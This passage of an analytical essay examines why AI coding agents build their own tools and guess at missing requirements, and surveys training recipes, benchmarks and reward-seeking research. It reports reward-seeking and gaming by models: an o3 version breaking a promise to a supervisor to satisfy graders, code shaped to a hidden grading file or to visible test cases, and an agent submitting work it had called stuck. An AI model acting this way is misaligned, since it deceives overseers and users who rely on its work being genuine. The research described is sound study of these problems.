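This penalty is meant to stop models from looking up leaked fixes, but looking for a library can also begin with a web search, so a model might learn to search less in general. In the wiki case, the user complained that Claude never searched for existing tools. Nobody has tested whether penalties like this one make models search less.

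Network restrictions also can't explain why agents duplicate a project's own functions, since those are already on the machine.

### Tasks without a user

Song and colleagues' agent has three basic tools, which let it run commands, edit files and submit its work, but not contact a person. Du and colleagues define a task as a problem statement, a code repository and a verifier, with no user. According to the Qwen Team, most agent training depends on automatic checks, so researchers rewrite tasks to fit the checks or drop those that don't fit. At least one leading company, Anthropic, goes further and also trains on ambiguous situations.

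The Qwen Team also filters out tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that don't match the instructions. Such tasks give unreliable rewards, and training on the remaining tasks improved a model's scores on two benchmarks and left a third about the same. But asking a question helps most when instructions are unclear. A model that trains only on clear tasks gets no practice in noticing missing information, and may come to treat every description as complete.

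Ye and colleagues handle gaps in the description differently. Their tests accept any reasonable choice when a detail is left open. For example, a test might require a certain type of error without fixing the wording of the message. This is fair to the agent, which can't know the intended wording. But it also means that any reasonable guess counts as correct, whereas a real user with a preference would reject some of those guesses.

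The Qwen Team analysed 535,737 rounds of real conversation between its company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20% of the engineers' messages expressed dissatisfaction. The most common reason was faulty execution, at 57%, but misunderstanding accounted for another 21%. Engineers were therefore dissatisfied because of a misunderstanding in roughly one of every 24 messages after the opening request. These figures are approximate because a Qwen model labelled the messages.

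Some environments also submit the agent's work for it. Song and colleagues found that about 20% of runs early in reinforcement learning reached a limit on time, turns or text before the agent submitted anything. The unsubmitted code was already correct in 24.3% of these runs, so about 5% of all runs at this stage solved the task but received no reward. The agents had often kept rewriting and rerunning their own tests.

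The researchers therefore had the system submit whatever code existed when a run hit its limit, and gave that code half the usual reward if it was correct. This stabilised training. It also gives an agent a reason to finish sooner, because correct code earns the full reward when the agent submits it itself.

This is only weak evidence that training encourages guessing at requirements, because the agents were mostly checking their work too much, and nothing suggests that they were waiting for information. More importantly, under all these recipes, with or without forced submission, an agent can earn a reward by handing in code but not by reporting that a requirement is missing. This is consistent with the runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway, though nobody has traced that behaviour to training.

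### Rebuilding libraries from scratch

Some tasks forbid reuse. *Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) required agents to rewrite 54 Python libraries. The researchers emptied every public function, deleted the private ones, and gave the agent the library's documentation and unit tests. Agents could look up general information on the web but not access the original repositories. The share of unit tests passed was the only measure of success.

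The easier libraries in Commit0 include cachetools (caching), PyJWT (signed login tokens) and marshmallow (data validation), and importing the finished versions would be cheating. Claude Code also often writes custom code for users' caching, login and validation.

Agents were poor at writing libraries from scratch in 2024. The best model tested on Commit0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 29% of the tests for the easier libraries. Commit0 is a benchmark, so it doesn't show that any model was trained on such tasks.

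More recent projects do train models to rebuild software. Ye and colleagues' tasks involve rebuilding on a smaller scale. Ye and colleagues also describe MindForge, a pipeline that gives an agent a program's documentation and a compiled copy to reproduce from scratch. Among newer benchmarks, ProgramBench requires agents to write whole programs, and Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that SWE-Marathon includes reproductions of entire libraries.

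Training on Ye and colleagues' tasks made Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 better at building. The share of ProgramBench tasks on which it passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. A model that builds more reliably will more often be rewarded for building, which could strengthen its habit of building in other tasks where it has a choice.

A model can't learn from these tasks when to use an existing library, because rebuilding is always the right answer. But it could learn to rebuild only when asked. A long specification of a missing feature looks very different from a user's request to "add caching", and no study has measured whether models that learn to rebuild from such specifications also do so when given short requests.

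### How agents behave before and after training

In two of these projects, agents read more of the existing code as training went on. They might be expected to read less if training on sealed tasks made them ignore it.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Ye and colleagues, MiMo-V2.5** | | |
| Read and search requests before the first edit | 27.2 | 40.1 |
| The same on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark outside the training set | 23.1 | 35.5 |
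| **Du and colleagues, Qwen3.5 in OpenHands** | | |
| Files explored before the first edit | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Runs in which the agent reread a file it had edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |

An agent has to find a function before it can call it, so more reading should make it easier to reuse the project's own code. But in RepoReuse, agents opened almost all their own relevant functions and still left many unused. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Du and colleagues measured how often agents called existing functions or libraries.

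The reward may not drive the extra reading either. On the same task, Ye and colleagues' runs with more exploration passed only 0.7 percentage points more often than those with less (margin of error −1.9 to +3.7). Runs in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 points more often, a clearer difference.

Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts, of which 1,000 were changes to real projects and 700 were command-line jobs. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, or zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before.

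Scores rose on all six benchmarks the researchers tried. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects, the pass rate went from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, the model completed five of 20 very long tasks, up from one. All three researchers work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and each score comes from a single run.

They then compared what the model did before and after training on the same tasks, and found four changes:

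- **It followed more of the specification.** In one task with 20 requirements, the original model put two functions in the wrong place and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all of them.
- **It tested what the user had asked for.** The original model tended to test only the cases that its own code was designed to handle.
- **It protected existing features.** Asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, the original model deleted two components that it should have kept.
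- **It checked its assumptions.** The original model treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, and then tested its solution against data built on the same mistake. The trained model worked out a two-dimensional case with a known answer and used that as a check.

The last change bears on guessing. Neither version had a reference answer, but the trained one found a way to test its solution independently. It built something to test with, since there was nobody to ask. On a task that required a decompressor for the Zstandard file format, the trained model first wrote a compressor to produce test files. On another, it wrote a Python emulator to check a hardware design one instruction at a time.

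These examples provide almost no evidence about reuse. The whole task was to write the compressor half of a Zstandard program, and the environment contained no existing program that could do the job. Writing a compressor there therefore doesn't show a preference for custom code, even though established software can already do this elsewhere. The study didn't count how often either version called a library or an existing function.

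They also provide little evidence about how the model handles missing requirements. The training specifications listed every requirement in detail, so the model learned to follow instructions more completely, which is different from noticing what the instructions leave out. The researchers concentrated on tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed, which helps explain the improvement but would hide any habit that got worse.

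Training also shortened runs in one study and lengthened them in another. The median DeepSWE run fell from 150 steps to 98 in Mehta and colleagues' study, while the average run of Du and colleagues' model in OpenHands rose from 47 turns to 83. Training on tests evidently doesn't produce one fixed style of work, so findings from one training recipe may not apply to another.

### What a pass rate leaves out

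Developers judge training recipes largely by benchmark scores. If a habit doesn't affect the score, they have little reason to prefer a recipe that avoids it, and may never notice the habit.

SWE-bench Verified gives agents the same kind of task as these training recipes do. Epoch AI, a research group, considers the task realistic because the agent gets what a project's maintainer would see. But a maintainer can also write back to the person who reported the issue.

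Suppose an issue doesn't say whether a sales report should include tax. An agent that asks and an agent that guesses correctly get the same score, although the same guess would be wrong for a user who wants the opposite. If the issue had said whether to include tax, the agents would have had nothing to ask, so the benchmark would not have tested their judgement about when to ask. Only a benchmark that records questions, like HiL-Bench, can distinguish the two agents.

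Pass rates don't measure duplication either, as the RepoReuse results showed. Ye and colleagues' pipeline removes test conditions that depend on the code's internal structure, so that a correct solution won't fail for being unusual. This makes the tests fairer, but it also lets a duplicate pass as easily as a call to the original.

Human reviewers can catch problems that tests miss. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers judged patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. About half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The Decoder reports that four experienced developers reviewed 296 contributions. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, published under the same title, the developers came from three projects and their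 approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores.

Duplication explains at most part of this gap. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, which could include needless custom code, but they also rejected patches that broke other code or failed to fix the problem. The Decoder stresses that many of the rejections were for such functional errors, which tests can evidently miss.

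The agents in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones may do better. The agents studied also couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human contributors normally can, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

A more recent benchmark, *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), shows how misleading a good score on visible cases can be. In its tasks, coding agents build other agents from written requirements. In the ten tasks that started from an empty folder, the coding agent could test its work on two example cases, and the researchers then tested the agent it had built on six hidden ones. Runs that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

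The hidden cases covered written requirements that the examples left out, so the builders didn't have to guess. Many had fitted their work to the examples, and some had written code that looked complete but did nothing when it ran. The tasks were unusually hard, and even the best builder averaged only 19.1, so the size of the drop probably doesn't apply to ordinary coding.

Epoch AI compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on real tasks from its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost the same on Epoch's general index of benchmarks, but on the real tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt.

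In *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) suggest why benchmark results can differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Many benchmarks also compare new models with older ones rather than with humans.

The 17-point gap doesn't measure building or guessing, and much of the work wasn't programming. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the earlier round's 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

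The near-tie on the index may also hide differences that benchmarks detected, because the index combines mathematics with software. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). This can't fully explain the later gap, though, because both models averaged 65% on Epoch's real tasks.

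## What else could explain the behaviour?

Training agents in sealed sandboxes and rewarding them for passing tests could teach them to build tools and to guess instead of asking, but nobody has traced either habit to this training. Agents might also build tools because they have become good at it, they can't open accounts, their instructions encourage it, or they don't know which packages exist. Several of these causes could operate at once, but they lead to different predictions about where building tools should be common and what would reduce it.

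### Building because it has become easy

A strong model can write a cache or a feature-flag system in minutes, so it gains less from using a library or a service. If this is why agents build their own tools, they should build more of them as they improve, and mostly where the library or service is easy to replace.

The data from Amplifying fit both predictions. Custom code's share of picks roughly doubled between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, and caching was among the categories where it rose most. Fable 5 still chose Stripe for all 21 payment picks and GitHub Actions for all 55 pipelines. A basic cache is a table of stored values with expiry times, whereas a payment system needs connections to banks and card networks.

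But Sonnet 4.5 could already write a basic cache. Its proposal to use Redis included a hand-written in-memory cache as a fallback, which covered much of what Fable 5 later wrote. Something other than the ability to write a basic cache must have changed.

A better version of the capability explanation is that newer models may write such code more reliably. According to its own output, Fable 5 tested its cache, and its feature-flag system handled details such as customers with no recorded subscription plan. Amplifying contrasts that system with a 262-character answer from Opus 4.6, but that answer only summarised a plan, so it's poor evidence of how good the older model's code would have been.

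Capability is also a poor explanation for why agents duplicate a project's own functions. In the RepoReuse benchmark, the configurations that solved more tasks tended to reuse more existing code, whereas this explanation would imply that they reuse less. That comparison covered only four models.

### Why two models agree

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 answered 248 of the same requests. Amplifying compared each model's most common pick for each request and found that the two agreed 95% of the time on whether to build or use a named tool, and 80% of the time on the exact tool. When asked to add a component library to one project, for example, Fable 5 installed Mantine and Opus 4.8 recommended shadcn/ui. Amplifying concludes that the whole generation of models shares a willingness to build, though the brands they choose vary.

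Part of the gap between the two figures comes from the comparison itself. Models that pick the same tool have made the same build-or-buy decision, so the 95% could not have been lower than the 80%. Both models picked named tools about four fifths of the time. If they had chosen independently, they would still have agreed on build or buy about two thirds of the time (0.214 × 0.205 + 0.786 × 0.795 ≈ 0.67), which is far below the actual 95%.

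Rising capability would produce this agreement, because two models of similar ability should find the same things easy to write. A change in training would too. Anthropic trained both models on data up to January 2026 and presumably used many of the same tasks and rewards. If it added more tasks that involve rebuilding software, both models could have picked up the habit.

The harness is a third possibility, because Claude Code also changed between the older models' runs and the newer ones'. A difference between generations could therefore come from anything that changed in those months. Running Sonnet 4.5 in the same version of Claude Code as Fable 5 would be an easy way to check whether the harness matters. Separating capability from training is harder, since training is how developers make models more capable.

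### Accounts, keys and failed installs

Many hosted services require an account and a secret key, which an agent usually can't obtain by itself. Fable 5 gave this reason for writing a login system in the browser-based invoicing app instead of using Supabase, a hosted service that provides databases and logins: "Supabase needs an account and API keys only you can create". The model arranged its code so the developer could switch to Supabase later by replacing one file.

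Amplifying concludes that the sign-up requirement was the only reason the model didn't pick Supabase. One sentence from the model can't establish that, because models, like people, can give a plausible reason for a choice they made for another reason. An experimenter could check by putting a working Supabase key in the project and repeating the request.

Fable 5's other choices suggest that it is often willing to pick services that require an account. In the same invoicing app, Supabase was its most common pick for databases (40%) and for the layer that handles data requests (60%), and both uses require an account. Some requests were only for a recommendation, though, and an agent can recommend a service without an account. The lack of an account may matter mainly when the agent itself has to make the feature work.

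For email in the Next.js project, Fable 5 chose Resend, a hosted service, in 86% of its picks. In the Python project, it wrote its own code to send mail through SMTP, the standard email protocol, 60% of the time. Resend requires a key in both projects. Amplifying attributes the difference to hosting, because the Python server can send its own mail while the platform for the Next.js project can't keep the necessary connection open. Fable 5 therefore chose the service where writing its own code was impractical, which suggests that needing an account is one of several factors in its choice.

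Account requirements can't explain why agents avoid free packages. React Hook Form needs no account, yet custom code's share of the forms category more than doubled between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5. Services also required accounts when Amplifying tested the older models, so the requirement alone doesn't explain the rise in custom code.

Access could have become more important, however, if newer models test their work more thoroughly. An agent can run a hand-written login system immediately, but it can't fully test a login system that still needs a key. Training on tests could teach a model to choose features it can check before it finishes, in which case access and reward would be parts of the same explanation.

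Installing a free package can also fail, and Twist and Zhang suspect this is one reason agents add so few. The problem would be worst where there is no network. In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong describes a cloud sandbox for Codex that has no network access while the agent works. Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine, where installs normally work. Yet in Ong's direct comparison, Claude Code wrote custom code slightly more often than Codex, so a lack of network access at the time of use can't be the whole cause.

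### What the instructions tell agents to do

Ong also quotes an undated excerpt from Claude Code's system prompt, which includes instructions to "use existing libraries and utilities" and to follow the project's existing patterns. The excerpt also includes the instruction "NEVER assume that a given library is available, even if it is well known."

The warning is presumably meant to stop the model from importing packages the project doesn't have. A model could obey it by checking what is installed, installing the package, or writing its own code. An empty project has no libraries to use, so the warning is the only part of this advice that still applies.

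An agent that followed these instructions would often use installed packages and rarely add new ones. Twist and Zhang found this pattern in real projects, but their data combine five agents with different instructions. According to Ong, Codex's system prompt focuses on version control and reading a project's instruction file, and neither it nor Claude Code's prompt names a preferred framework. Agents also duplicate helper functions, although Claude Code's prompt tells the model to reuse existing ones.

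The laboratories' published guidance seems to favour reuse, if anything. Ong reports that OpenAI, in its guide to GPT-5, recommends a list of libraries for building web interfaces, including React and Zustand. Anthropic warns in its developer guide that some Claude models tend to overengineer, and gives instructions to restrain them. The company probably would not publish such a warning if its own instructions were the only source of the habit.

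Instructions better explain why agents guess. One of the sample prompts in Anthropic's guide includes an instruction to proceed on a best guess. Agents in Ambig-SWE seldom asked unless instructed to, and in UnderSpecBench the same model asked much more often in some harnesses than in others. An agent may therefore guess because its harness includes an instruction to keep working, regardless of what it learned in training.

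However, permission to ask isn't enough, since the four main models in HiL-Bench had a tool for asking and still missed most blockers in the software tasks.

### Not knowing, or not looking

An agent may build its own tool because its model doesn't know that a suitable package exists. The package may be obscure, or newer than the model's training data. If this were the main reason agents build their own tools, models would never mention the established tool in their answers, and models with newer training data would build less.

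By contrast, Amplifying found that Fable 5 often named well-known services without picking them. It named LaunchDarkly in 38% of its feature-flag answers and SendGrid in 55% of its email answers, but never picked either. Redis appeared in 96% of the caching answers, usually as something to adopt later. Redis dates from 2009 and LaunchDarkly from 2014, so even the oldest model in the comparison had both in its training data, and the two models with the newest data built the most.

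These products are famous, unlike a parser for wiki markup. Even so, agents seem to know a wide range of packages. Twist and Zhang counted 3,988 different outside packages in the agents' imports, although many were probably already in files that the agents had read. When agents added a dependency, they specified its version 75% of the time. Earlier research found that chat models mentioned versions in only about 9% of discussions of libraries. The two settings aren't directly comparable, but the agents seem to have some skill at managing packages.

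Outdated knowledge more obviously leads models to misuse libraries than to replace them. Twist and Zhang cite earlier work in which models still reused library code but called functions that the library's developers had marked as obsolete. A failed call could then lead an agent to give up on the library and write a replacement, which would make outdated knowledge an indirect cause of building.

Ong argues that training data matter most, because models drift towards whatever is common in them. As evidence, Ong reports that different wordings of a request led to the same choice about 76% of the time. Any stable preference would have that effect, including one that a model learned from rewards. Popularity also explains which library a model picks better than why it picks none, since a popular library is by definition common in public code. (Public code contains plenty of hand-written caches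 and login systems too, so imitation could encourage either.)

A model can also know a library but fail to think of it. In the wiki case, the user complained that Claude never searched for existing tools, but we can't tell from this whether Claude knew about pywikibot. One could test for this by opening a new session after an agent has built something and asking which library does the same job. If the model names one immediately, it knew the library but didn't use it. Better search wouldn't fully solve the problem, because agents in RepoReuse often opened functions and then didn't use them.

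### Pursuing the grader or keeping a habit

If training does cause agents to build their own tools or guess instead of asking, it could do so in at least two ways. A model could have learned to think about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, and to choose whatever it expects the grader to favour, which researchers call reward-seeking. Or it could have picked up a habit that went along with success in training, and kept it without thinking about a grader. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour in the first case but not in the second.

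Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this difference to measure reward-seeking. Their method works as follows:

1. They write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, about an invented world. In one world, graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. A second world reverses the preferences.
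2. They train one copy of a model on each set of documents. The documents describe what graders and users like, but not how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate an example.
3. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare their choices.

One of the styles was the list comprehension, a compact alternative to a loop for building a list in Python. Suppose a model uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers when it believes that graders like them and users don't, and in 40% when it believes the reverse. That is a shift of 30 percentage points towards the grader's preference. The opposing preference is necessary because a model that only wants to please users might otherwise assume that they like whatever graders like. The researchers saw models make this kind of inference in early trials without it. They also tested the method on three models, which they had trained to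 please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader, but their choices between other authorities changed little. In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke it 87% of the time if it believed graders rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it believed they rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

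None of the tests involved a choice between a library and custom code. They also show what a model does once it has learned a grader's preference, not how often it thinks about graders in ordinary work. In one transcript that comes closer to over-building, a model added an unrelated text-parsing pattern to its code because a hidden grading file checked for it. The researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

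Højmark and colleagues also review evidence about the two Claude models that wrote the most custom code. Anthropic found internal signs that Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the model hadn't mentioned grading. Suppressing Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. These findings make reward-seeking plausible in both models, but they don't link it to writing custom code.

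Reinforcement learning also doesn't always seem to have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, but the effect didn't appear. This was one person's project during a training course, on a different model, so it limits how far the o3 result generalises more than it undermines the result itself.

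Habits can spread without reward-seeking. Soubki and colleagues trained a simple table of probabilities, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a trait that the reward ignored, and varied how strongly the trait was correlated with good answers. Training made the trait more common when it was correlated with good answers and rarer when it was correlated with bad ones. A table of probabilities can't hold beliefs about a grader, so the trait must have spread through correlation alone. If no answer had the trait to begin with, training couldn't create it.

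How common a habit is before reinforcement learning therefore matters a great deal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a way to predict its growth under GRPO:

push towards a behaviour = learning constant × share of attempts with the behaviour × their average advantage

In the earlier invented example, half of the attempts built their own tool and had an average advantage of +0.5, so the push was 0.25 times the learning constant. If only 5% had built a tool, with the same average advantage, the push would have been a tenth as strong. The Beam team found that the starting rate and average advantage together predicted changes more accurately than the starting rate alone, because some behaviours became much more or less common during training. The team studied behaviours relevant to safety, but a developer could measure the same two things for custom code.

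Varied training may favour reward-seeking over narrower habits. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Working out what the grader checks is one such strategy. Writing your own parser is a narrower habit that is useful in a sandbox where installs fail but may be a disadvantage in one where they work.

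Habit seems the simpler explanation for library choice, because a model can write a small cache and leave a note about Redis without considering how it will be graded. It is less clear why an agent that knows it is stuck submits an answer anyway. It could be acting from habit, or it could expect an unfinished task to score zero.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Published training recipes differ in whether agents have network access, but they also use different models and tasks. A fair test would train four copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same reward for passing. One copy could install packages and ask a simulated user questions, another could only install packages, a third could only ask, and the fourth could do neither. The experimenter would measure how often the model built its own tools, reused libraries and asked questions before training, then test every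 copy both with and without packages and a user.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Rewards in sealed environments | Copies trained without packages build more even when packages are available, and those trained without a user ask less even when a user is there |
| Capability | All four build more than the original model, by similar amounts |
| Access at the time of use | All four build when packages are missing and reuse when they aren't |
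| Instructions | All four change in the same way when the system prompt changes |
| Knowledge | All four build less when they get a list of suitable packages |
| Habits from earlier training | All four build and ask about as often as the original model |

More than one explanation in the table could be true. For instance, instructions might explain much of why agents guess instead of asking, while training in sealed environments might explain some of why they build their own tools.

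Some tasks should require a useful package that isn't already installed, because otherwise access to more packages would make no difference. The package registry would have to exclude releases that contain the answer. Some tasks should also leave out information that only the user can supply. Access to packages could help a copy learn faster, so the experimenter should compare copies when their pass rates are similar. Otherwise, the effects of capability would again be confused with those of training.

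Each condition would also need several training runs, because in Soubki and colleagues' experiment with hints, runs with the same settings sometimes produced different habits. With only one run per condition, a difference due to chance could be mistaken for an effect of the sandbox.

If the copies trained without packages did build more, Højmark and colleagues' method could help explain why. The experimenter would make two versions of such a copy. One would get documents in which graders reward established libraries and users prefer self-contained code, and the other would get documents in which those preferences are swapped. A reward-seeking model would import more libraries in the first version than in the second, while a model with a fixed habit would keep writing its own parser in both.

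## When is building or guessing the right choice?

Users are sometimes better off when an agent writes its own tool. A library saves the work of writing code, but somebody has to vet it, install it and keep it up to date. This extra work matters more as code becomes easier to write.

### Replacing part of a library

In *Software Supply Chains are Dead*, Singla and Davis (2026) argue for building. They were developing an accessibility tool that had to convert formulas from MathML, a standard format for mathematics, into the format Microsoft Office uses. Existing converters could do this, but adopting one would have meant vetting it, dealing with its licence and adding Java to their cloud servers, which would have used up memory they needed for traffic.

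They asked Claude how large the job was. It counted about thirty relevant kinds of MathML element and judged that each could be translated directly. Claude then wrote a converter in an hour, with 1,400 lines of code and 1,500 lines of tests. The converter worked on their sample formulas the first time.

Singla and Davis argue for building a converter this way when its behaviour is bounded and testable, not for every converter. Their converter was bounded because they could list what it had to handle, and testable because Microsoft publishes a toolkit that can check Office files.

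They then tried the idea on nine JavaScript packages, with 20 projects for each. In each of the 180 cases, an agent running Claude Opus found where the project used the package, wrote only the functions it needed, and removed the package. Of the 64,634 tests and other checks that had passed before, 99.8% still passed. The packages had an average of 82 functions or other exports, and the replacements had fewer than six.

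The 99.8% figure overstates how well the replacements worked, because a project can have thousands of tests that never touch the package. Counted by project, 14 of the 180 replacements (8%) broke at least one check. The agent had no failures with nanoid, which generates random IDs, but broke something in four of the 20 projects that used lodash, a large collection of general-purpose functions.

### Attacks on packages

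Another of the nine packages was Axios, which JavaScript programs use to make web requests. According to *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, two releases of Axios began installing malware on 31 March 2026 that gave attackers remote access. Singla and Davis's agent had replaced Axios in 18 of 20 projects without breaking a check. A project that had replaced Axios this way would have been safe from the attack, unless another of its packages relied on Axios.

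Such attacks have been frequent this year. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the registry that hosts Python packages, describes malicious releases of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. In May, a self-spreading program infected 169 npm packages in a day, according to security researchers at Unit 42. Zanki (2026) reported in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that attackers compromised a memory system for AI agents on both registries in September.

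These attacks are a good reason to have fewer dependencies, but setting the installer to ignore very recent releases is an easier defence than rewriting dependencies. The delay gives others time to find the malware. PyPI gives three days as an example, and CISA recommended seven after the Axios attack. CISA's later alert, *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026), advised waiting at least three hours. That would have been just long enough to avoid LiteLLM's malicious release, but the malicious release of telnyx, another Python package, stayed up for three hours and 42 minutes.

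Waiting doesn't help if nobody notices the malware. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that has put eight malicious packages on npm since August 2023.

### Invented packages and old versions

Agents add risks when they choose packages from memory. They sometimes name a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can register that name and publish malware under it. Sharma and colleagues cite a study of 576,000 code samples in which at least 5.2% of the packages that frontier models recommended were invented. Agents also request old versions, which may have security holes that newer releases have fixed.

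Their tool, YUL, checks dependencies before an agent can save them:

1. The agent tries to edit the project's list of dependencies, or to install a specific version.
2. YUL intercepts the attempt and looks up each package in its registry.
3. It blocks any package that doesn't exist and any version requirement that rules out the latest release.
4. The agent gets a message with the right version, or a request to choose a real package, and tries again.

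For example, an agent that asks for NumPy 1.26.4 learns that the latest version is 2.5.4.

Without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 requested an outdated version in 29% of the runs in which it used the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With YUL installed, Opus 5.5 ended on the latest version in 39 of the 42 runs in which it first tried an outdated one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54.

Most of Opus 5.5's outdated versions came from GitHub Actions, where no install command looks up the latest release and both agents chose outdated versions every time. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus 5.5 and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent asked for an outdated version in Python or JavaScript. Sharma and colleagues counted old versions whether or not they were vulnerable, and the agents chose some of them deliberately. For instance, one project had to run on Java 7, so both agents usually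 chose an old release of the Kotlin language.

YUL's rule also conflicts with the advice to wait before installing new releases. While the malicious LiteLLM release was the newest, YUL would have rejected a safe older version and directed the agent to the malware. A better rule might require the newest release that is at least a few days old, with an exception for security fixes. YUL also accepts any package that exists, so it can't protect an agent that invents a package name an attacker has already registered.

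### How cheap code has become

A port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is evidence that code has become cheap. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per original line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

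Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5, so the company benefits from a favorable account. But Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June.

The conditions were unusually good for an agent. The old code specified exactly what the new code had to do, and the tests, which made more than a million checks, could run on the new version without changes. At least two other Claude sessions also reviewed each change, with instructions to find bugs. An agent that writes a parser in response to a one-line request normally has no such specification, tests or reviewers.

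The port still relies on outside libraries for large parts of Bun's work, including JavaScriptCore, the engine that runs the JavaScript. The team plans to keep using such libraries even though code is now this easy to produce.

### Costs that come later

The new Bun passed a million checks but still had regressions. Sumner lists 19 known ones, all since fixed. In one, Claude had left a placeholder value in the code that handles long file names. The placeholder cut the number of names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

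Scientists have had similar trouble using agents to improve or rewrite research software. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight such projects. Across the projects, agents changed default settings or silently skipped cases, and the output still looked plausible. Some of these problems appeared only with real data. One team replaced STAR, a widely used program that matches fragments of RNA to a genome. The team had to trace individual fragments through both programs to get past 90% agreement with the original. The new program now agrees with STAR on more than 99.8% of a test set of 10,000 fragments.

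Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at OpenAI, and the teams reported their own results. The reported successes therefore warrant more caution than the failures, which the teams had no obvious motive to exaggerate.

In seven of the eight projects, people spent most of their effort checking the work. Agents have reduced that effort much less than the effort of writing code. Assuming a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, the MathML converter and its tests would take almost ten hours to read, though Claude wrote them in one.

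When a library's developers fix a bug, every project that uses the library can get the fix by updating. A hand-written replacement doesn't receive these updates, so Singla and Davis recommend recording what each replacement was based on and watching the original for changes. If ten projects each have their own replacement, somebody has to do this ten times. Security scanners that look for known vulnerable packages also won't find the replacements.

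**Security.** Singla and Davis consider security-sensitive code riskier to replace, but none of their nine packages was a login library, so their results don't show how much riskier. Ordinary tests are a poor guide here. A login system that forgets to check whether a token has expired will pass every test that uses a fresh token. (Many of the "custom" login systems in Amplifying's study left the riskiest parts to libraries.)

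After the port, the Bun team began fuzzing its parsers around the clock, which means feeding them automatically generated input. The parsers had already passed the whole test suite, but 100 billion runs of fuzzing led to about 15 proposed fixes. Some of these bugs may have come from the old code, but Bun's tests had still missed them, and an agent's own tests for a new parser are unlikely to be as thorough.

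**Ownership.** Somebody also has to maintain the new code for years. Li and colleagues warn that easy rewrites could split users among several similar programs, none of which gets enough human checking to be trustworthy. The developers of the STAR replacement gave it to a consortium so its future wouldn't depend on one person. That made sense because nobody was actively maintaining STAR.

A Rust rewrite of FastQC, a program that checks the quality of genetic data, ran three times as fast as the Java original. The rewrite's developers then made the same improvements to the original, which became three times as fast too, so users could get the speed without switching.

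Reuse can also fail, and an abandoned library offers few of the usual benefits. Li and colleagues cite a study of 98 biology tools in which 57% didn't install when researchers followed the instructions. The researchers couldn't install 28% even after manual repairs.

### A cache and a parser

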